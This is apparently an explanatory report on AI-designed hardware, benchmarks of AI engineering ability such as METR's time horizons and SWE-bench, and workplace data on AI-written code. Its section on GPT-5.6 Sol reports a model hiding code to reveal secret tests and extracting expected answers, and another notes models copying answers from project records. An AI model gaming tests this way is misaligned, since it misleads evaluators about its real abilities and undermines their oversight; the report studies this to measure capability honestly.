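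The results don't look like human designs. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes an article in which Sengupta says one amplifier looked more like a QR code than the usual symmetrical structures. The squares in such a pattern all affect the signal together, so it is hard to say what any one of them is for. But the group had some of the chips made, and they worked. Boing Boing also relays the claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

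That claim comes from the designers, and it would be stronger if another laboratory had repeated the measurements. Making the chips was still an important test, because some patterns may score well only because the neural network is wrong about them.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, senses gravitational waves by comparing laser beams that travel along two arms, each four kilometres long. Krenn and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could find a better layout. They described a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that becomes a different detector when its settings change. For example, setting a mirror to let all light through effectively removes it. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings. The search ran 1,000 optimisations at a time and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

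The researchers compared the new designs with LIGO Voyager, a design by human physicists for the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors. They first had a program tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each scientific goal, so a new design could beat it only by having a better layout. At least 50 designs did. The best one for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. The best one for studying exploding stars was 1.6 times as sensitive.

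A detector that is *s* times as sensitive can detect the same event *s* times as far away, so it covers *s*³ times the volume of space. An improvement of 4.1 times therefore means about 69 times as many mergers, and one of 1.6 times means about four times as many exploding stars. Rana Adhikari, a physicist on the team, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the existing LIGO detectors would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if their builders had known of the program's ideas. That would mean a third to a half more events.

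All these gains are simulated, and the search exposed weaknesses in the simulations. The team scored each design at 100 frequencies. If they used fewer, the program produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies being scored. After simplifying their best designs, the team also found that those with short cavities would suffer unacceptable noise from heat in the mirror coatings. They had to raise the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimise the designs again.

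Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's laboratory, lists other noise sources that the score still leaves out, including ground vibrations and the movement of the wires that hold the mirrors. Including them might change which layouts are best. According to the page, a builder would have to get some beam splitters right to within about 0.1%, while other parts could be off by 10%.

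Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the program's first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". Even after the team cleaned them up, understanding one design took months. That design sent the light around an extra ring three kilometres long, and seemed to rely on a theory for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. For the neutron-star detector, the team had to accept half the original sensitivity to get a layout simple enough to present.

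An earlier program from Krenn's group designed a tabletop experiment to entangle particles of light that had never interacted, linking them so that measuring one gives information about the other. The layout was so unlike the standard one that Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong", but a mathematical analysis showed that it was right. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked.

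Faster verifiers allow wider searches, but they make more mistakes. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow detector simulator. The network scores candidates quickly, the slow simulator checks the promising ones, and the results become new training data. Within hours, this method found better designs than the older optimiser found in five days.

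### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for better computer programs by using large language models to propose changes, rather than making them at random. A user has to provide a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which most AI software runs. Multiplying two two-by-two grids the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A four-by-four grid is a two-by-two grid of smaller grids, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows when a program applies the new method repeatedly to multiply larger grids. Grids with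 4,096 rows and columns take six applications, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Anyone can check with algebra that the method works for every pair of such grids, including pairs nobody has tested. It might still run slowly on a particular computer.

Google DeepMind also reported gains in its own operations, which it measured itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one frequently used piece of code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These two figures are consistent if that code had taken up about 5% of the training time.

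*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't depend on one company's software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to software that calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. Here too, a human expert writes the instructions, the first example and the evaluator.

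Writing the constraints and scores can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which ones would lead to valid solutions. They often realised that a requirement was missing only when they saw results that broke it.

### The AlphaChip dispute

Chip designers decide where to put large blocks such as memories, a step called macro placement. Bad positions lead to longer wires, which make a chip slower and waste power. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program, later named AlphaChip, could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. The program used reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error, placing the blocks one at a time and getting a score at the end.

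Critics disputed this, partly because outsiders couldn't check results on Google's unpublished chips. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised) sets out the fullest case against it. As of November 2025, its authors knew of no published independent reproduction. They also tested AlphaChip on public designs, both training it from scratch and starting from the trained model Google released in August 2024.

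They compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It moves blocks at random and always keeps a move that improves the layout. It also keeps a move that makes the cost worse by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/*T*)

where *T* starts high and gradually falls. Early on, the program can therefore escape from a mediocre layout by accepting some bad moves, and later it accepts hardly any. On a design with 532 blocks, simulated annealing produced shorter wires and a better score than AlphaChip, using a fraction of the time and computing power.

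Google's defenders reply that the company has used AlphaChip in production on sections of chips with over 500 blocks. This doesn't contradict the critics' result, because AlphaChip may save Google's engineers a lot of work even if a much older program would save them more. The wire length and the score don't settle which program is better either, since what counts is the speed, power and area of the finished chip. The critics also leave open whether older methods will stay ahead.

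In the other cases, the baseline was usually a human design. The critics showed that beating humans may be weak evidence that a new method is good, because a simple search might beat them too. Neither side has shown that AlphaChip's placements are reliably better than the best human work on publicly available designs.

The score itself is also in doubt. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that a good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and enough room for the wires. It favours learning the score from experts' layouts instead of writing it by hand, which means the experts supply the specification through their layouts without ever stating it.

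### Agents that design whole processors

By 2026, AI agents (language models that use software tools over many steps) could do much more of the engineering. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent made by their company, Verkor, turned 219 words of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours without human help. They believe this had not been done before.

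The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it and wrote code describing the circuit. It then ran test programs on the simulated circuit and compared the results with Spike's, an established simulator of how such a processor should behave. In one case, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still ran an instruction it should have skipped. The agent traced the fault to the part of the circuit that discards unwanted instructions. Once the basic design worked, the agent produced several full layouts and picked the fastest.

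The processor beats human work only in design time. Human teams need 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, but those chips are vastly more complicated than this one. The agent's target was 1.6 GHz, and it reached 1.48. Krishna and colleagues compare the processor's performance to that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. They checked the design only in simulation, with 7-nanometre design rules that universities use for research and that no factory follows exactly.

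Experts would have little trouble explaining the result. The agent chose a well-known type of multiplier, and the slowest path in its fastest layout was much like that of a classic 1980s processor design. Its mistakes were stranger. It once reasoned that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit, which is wrong because the parts of a circuit all work at once.

The wording of the requirements made a big difference. A processor takes

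time = *N* × *CPI* / *f*

to run a program of *N* instructions, where *CPI* is the average number of clock cycles per instruction and *f* is the clock rate. The requirements limited *CPI* to 1.5. Without that line, the agent sometimes produced much worse processors, even though the requirements also told it to maximise a standard performance score. A processor with a *CPI* of 2 at 1.6 GHz would hit the target clock rate but take about 23% longer to run a program than one with a *CPI* of 1.5 at 1.48 GHz. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced chip architects would still have to guide such systems.

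*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes another group of agents, which improved a simple processor and ran it on a physical circuit board with the same general kind of chip that Thompson used. A person set the goals at each stage, suggested the main ideas and approved the work. The project recorded 115 simulations but only four runs on the board, because real tests are slower.

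*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), from the University of Maryland, includes one example at each stage. Agents found a sequence of control pulses for a quantum device that performed more than ten times better in simulation. They also designed a microwave part ready to manufacture, and got a spectrometer working on live equipment with a precision of about 1 Hz.

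### What the checks covered

These designs have passed very different checks.

| Design | Hardest check it passed | Reported gain over human work |
|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | Flight in space | Outperformed the contractor's antenna |
| Thompson's circuit | Tests on a real chip | Probably smaller, but no direct comparison |
| Princeton radio chips | Measurements on prototypes | Better bandwidth, power and efficiency |
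| Gravitational-wave detectors | Simulation | 1.6 to 4.1 times as sensitive for two goals |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Algebraic proof | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| AlphaChip | Use in Google's chips | Disputed |
| Verkor's processor | Simulation | Faster to design, not a faster chip |

Experts' ability to explain a design was a poor predictor of whether it would surprise them. Nobody understood Thompson's circuit, but it worked at every temperature the search had covered. The detectors with narrow peaks were easy to understand once somebody had examined them, but they weren't what the team wanted. In both cases, the problems came from conditions that the score didn't include.

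Explanations help people predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tested. An engineer who knows why an ordinary digital circuit works also knows roughly how hot it can get before it fails. For an opaque design, people may have only test results to rely on, and the number of tests they need grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Testing every combination of three levels each of temperature, voltage and eight other conditions would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tests. At Thompson's five seconds per test, that is more than three days for a single candidate. In practice, engineers have to choose which conditions to test, and they may leave out one that matters.

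Another precaution is to hide some of the tests. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) gave agents one public example, then judged their circuits on a wider set of hidden inputs, including unusual cases from the specification. An agent that had fitted its design to the example would fail, though the hidden tests cover only the cases their writers thought of.

In these cases, people found it hard to foresee what form a superhuman design would take, but they could usually predict how it would perform in the conditions they had checked. None of the cases tests whether people could predict the wider effects of such designs on an industry or a society, so we can't rule out a prediction horizon there.

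These cases also don't show how often this kind of search succeeds, because researchers seldom publish searches that found nothing and journalists seldom cover them. Picking the best-scoring design from a search can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a program produces 1,000 designs that are all really 10% better than the human one, and a simulator measures each with a typical random error of 2 percentage points. The best-looking design will seem about 16.5% better because its error happened to be large and favourable. A fresh test would show about 10%, which is one reason to trust built and tested results over the best score from a simulation.

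A more useful record would list every problem that somebody tried. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) comes closer to this than most, and reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve only matched the best known solution on most of them, and found a better one on several.

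## Tests of machines on engineering tasks

Successes like the NASA antenna don't show how much of engineering machines can do. Standardised tests help because they give every machine the same list of problems and count failures as well as successes. Most of the best-known tests use software problems, where a computer can check the answers.

### METR's task time horizon

A score of 70% on a test means little unless you know how hard the test was. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It defines a model's task time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. This measure is unrelated to the prediction horizon, despite the similar name.

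METR first establishes how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task.

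Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is ½, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is *h* / 4^(1/*b*).

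METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as about four hours (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). If we take the first figure as exactly 16 hours, *b* is 1 and the curve gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
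| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

So a model with a 16-hour horizon may be reliable enough to work unsupervised only on tasks of a few minutes. The top row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. An earlier version of the test gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they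 already meet the "faster" part of superhuman engineering on those tasks.

The curve is an outcome prediction because it gives the odds that a model will succeed without describing the steps it will take. In the table, the uncertainty about the result is one bit for a 16-hour task but only 0.08 bits for a ten-minute one, the same as for a chess game between players 800 rating points apart. People can also be fairly sure that the model will fail at a task that takes months. As models improve, the tasks with uncertain results get longer, but this doesn't make the future harder to predict.

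### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR (2026) released the current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The first four rows below come from its results. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
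| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the January results, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

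The last interval is so wide because the test has too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. If a model solves most of the 31, its horizon depends on a handful of failures and on guesses about how long those tasks would take a person. Cotra wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

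Two outside analyses looked at how much the method matters. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*). Counting people's failed attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grew with the length of the task would. METR might have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

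The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), examines whether each equal multiple of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty for AI. It estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming its shape in advance. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

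### Three horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results, depending on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In its trial submissions on one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same basic software.

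| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks.

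Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, but counting it as success credits the model with engineering it didn't do. Evolved circuits exploited their scoring in much the same way in the 1990s, but these models can read the instructions and look for weak points in a test.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions.

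### Faulty questions in SWE-bench

Even an honest solution can fail if the test is wrong. OpenAI explains that in SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, an agent receives the code of a real project and a description of a fault, and must change the code to fix it. Automated tests then check whether the fix works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 problems, which AI companies soon used to advertise their models.

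OpenAI gave up on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the problems "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had seen some of them during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore caused by faulty tests.

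OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 731 public problems in four programming languages, whereas Verified used one. OpenAI later audited this set too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some were too strict, too vague or misleading because their makers had taken them from real projects. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied the answers from the projects' records of past changes.

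Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. If the tests for 30% of problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect engineer would score 70%, but a model that had memorised the expected answers could score 100%. Gains above 70% might then reflect more memorising rather than better engineering.

Given what the audits found, small differences between models' scores are close to meaningless, though this doesn't show that machines are worse at software than people thought. The audits also illustrate how hard it is to write a complete specification. The test problems came from working programmers, who could ask one another what an unclear description meant, but a machine taking the test usually can't ask.

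### Other kinds of engineering

METR's main tests consist mostly of software engineering, machine learning and computer security tasks, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covers other fields, including self-driving cars and agents that operate a computer. Much of the data for this wider comparison is less reliable. The paper found similar exponential trends across fields but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model's horizon is 16 hours in software and a hundred times shorter in another field, its horizon there is less than ten minutes.

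Mechanical, structural and electrical engineers can't assume that their field is near the software end. Testing a machine in these fields is also slower. If an aircraft bracket has to survive ten million loads and a rig can apply 20 a second, one test takes almost six days. METR gives each model six attempts, and testing six brackets one after another would take about five weeks. A simulation would be much quicker, but the model could then pass by exploiting errors in the simulation.

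A fair comparison also needs human engineers who work on the same specification with the same tools. Verkor's processor had no such comparison, and it was much simpler than the chips that human teams spend years designing. To measure a time horizon for bracket design, researchers would have to pay engineers to design the same brackets and time their work. Until such comparisons exist, results on software tasks are poor evidence that machines are superhuman at engineering in general.

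Progress may be uneven even within computing. Epoch AI checked whether AI had begun to improve faster and found a speed-up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to check automatically, which makes them easy to use in training. The tests that are easiest for researchers to run are therefore likely to be the ones on which machines look best.

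### A training program made 52 times faster

Anthropic uses a task with a simpler score. It gives a model a program that trains a small AI system, asks the model to make the program run faster, and measures the speed-up. Early results were about 3×, and the best by 2026 was about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up.

The machine's 52-fold speed-up looks like superhuman engineering on a well-specified problem, at least against one day of human work. It doesn't make the machine 13 times as good as a person who achieves a 4-fold speed-up, because speed-ups multiply. Someone who made the program 4 times faster in four to eight hours, and then did the same again, would make it 16 times faster. At that rate, a 52-fold speed-up would take about 2.85 rounds, or 11 to 23 hours. In practice, the later rounds would probably take longer,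 because people find the easy savings first. The published comparison stops at eight hours, so we can't tell from it whether a good engineer could match the machine in a week, or ever.

The result also depends on how inefficient the original program was, since efficient code leaves little room for improvement. Anthropic reported these figures about its own models.

### Trials with working programmers

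A test of machines working alone can't show whether they help an engineer. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps programmers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would have taken an hour without it took about 71 minutes. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also cites this result. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, or to about 46 minutes for the same job. Afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

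The AI tools slowed the programmers in the trial, even though the best models at the time had horizons of about an hour on METR's own tasks. The two results are about different kinds of work, and engineering firms do plenty of both. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and it compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. The programmers in the trial had years of experience with their projects. They knew many things that nobody had written down, and they could often do in minutes what would take a newcomer hours. They also had to check and correct the AI's work.

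In February 2026, METR (2026) reported new data on how much AI speeds up programmers. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because AI's popularity had biased the sample. Some programmers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help, which left METR with tasks on which AI mattered less.

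The first trial is now a poor guide to how useful AI is, because the models it tested are long out of date. Its finding about the programmers' beliefs is less dated. They were wrong about how AI had affected their own work even after they had done it, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Superhuman intelligence can't explain the mistake, because the models were worse engineers than the people using them.

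### Research without an answer key

In all these tests, someone other than the machine chose the problem. Researchers have recently begun to test machines on work that includes deciding what is worth doing, and they have to score that decision separately from the engineering.

An agent given an open research question might write working code, run every experiment and still produce a paper that experts don't think answers the question. Automatic tests of the code would not detect that failure.

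METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks than the original test. The researchers also say in their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged that none would be useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

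The models are improving at this too. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But progress is hard to plot when a group of people judges the work, because their standards may differ or change. METR had met a milder version of this problem in software, where agents did substantially worse when its reviewers judged their work as a whole than when it only ran automatic tests. OpenAI's own research tasks are also messier than METR's original ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of the OpenAI tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

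The evidence is too thin to conclude that machines will stay weak at choosing what to build, because most of it concerns AI research and comes from a single year. It does show that machines' high scores on problems they are given are not enough evidence that they can judge well which problems to work on. Machines are still largely untested on Vinge's Mongo Projects, whose customers can describe only vaguely what they want.

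Researchers have not tested whether automating engineering creates a prediction horizon, a point beyond which predictions fail. To do so, they would have to ask people to forecast events, then see whether the forecasts got worse as machines got better at engineering. The tests described here record whether a machine solved a problem. Only METR's first programming trial also included forecasts, and those were about how long the programmers' own tasks would take.

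## Records from workplaces where machines do engineering

A company has to choose its own problems, get its staff to accept new work and find customers who want it, whereas in a test somebody else chooses the problem and marks the answer. Software companies keep the best records of this process, because their tools log who changed which lines of code and when.

### How much code machines write

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the six months were up, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of the company's teams. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged lines (those accepted into the company's shared code) on average across Anthropic.

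The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An Anthropic spokesperson had put it at 70 to 90% in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The share was much lower elsewhere. Fortune cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's software. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at his company at about 30%, but that was earlier, in April 2025.

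These shares depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The figure of over 80% covers only lines merged into production, and the company counts a line as Claude's only if it can trace the line to Claude.

Claude's share of the code also doesn't show how much work gets done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% and output has grown fivefold. If she now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, its share is still 80% but output hasn't grown. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

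In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which was the result the engineer in charge had asked for. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If that is even roughly right, Claude worked much faster than any person could.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move it from Zig to Rust.

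The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran four groups of 16 copies of Claude, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days. Each change went through two AI reviews for faults before it was added to the code. At the end of this stage nothing compiled, so the computer couldn't turn the code into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. The main work took 11 days, and Sumner spent most of them watching the agents, reading samples of their output and changing their instructions when he saw a problem.

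The change added more than a million lines of code, which would take about five weeks to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. In an extract posted on the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, Sumner asked how anyone could responsibly accept so much code. Much of Sumner's answer was a test suite with a million assertions, each of which checks that the program behaves correctly in a particular case. The tests didn't depend on the programming language, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions.

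Sumner didn't expect the port to work until a large part of the test suite began to pass. Although he was wrong about what the machine could do, he always knew how a successful port would behave, because it would do the same as the old Bun. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to Sumner (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of the new version in it.

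Sumner works for the company that sells the model, but outsiders can run Bun themselves. The case is unusual mainly because the old program served as an almost complete specification, and few engineering projects start with a working copy of what they are supposed to produce.

### One company's attempt to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a whole company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells software to other businesses, has several hundred engineers, and does not limit their spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code.

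The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. They worked in logarithms, so that gains add up. Starting to use AI added 0.11, and accumulated use had added about another 0.27 by April 2026. The combined gain was therefore

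e^(0.11 + 0.27) ≈ 1.46

or 46%. They take this as their main estimate. In their model, each doubling of the number of lines a developer has ever produced with AI goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests, so it takes many doublings to get a large gain. The researchers warn that cause and effect may partly run the other way here, because productive people also use the tools more.

Developers can split their work into smaller pieces to hit a target. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But two other statistical methods put the average gain from adopting AI at only 14 to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case, so other firms should probably expect smaller gains.

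The company reached its target in the tenth month, so the chief technology officer had judged the headline number well, although a target isn't quite a forecast because people work to meet it. Explaining the result was harder. The researchers tested whether releases of better models had caused jumps in output. As a check, they also tested a fictitious release dated August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Even with complete records, they couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of people using AI more.

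### From code to products

Merging a pull request is only one step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages of making software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

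| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the 30% figure leaves out any effect of agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

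Demirer and colleagues think that human work at the later stages holds output back. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that has to follow, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Take a single stage that depends equally on code *X* and human effort *H*. With this elasticity, its output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

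If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises *Y* to 1.21. Unlimited code raises *Y* only to 1.26, because the people are then doing all they can.

Review is one such stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Another difficulty is fitting new code into old systems. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in parts of the company's code begun since 2022. In older parts, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The newer parts also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

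Someone also has to decide what is worth making. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. A finished product also needs users, and AI can't create demand just by writing more code. Demirer and colleagues studied four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never reached even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which.

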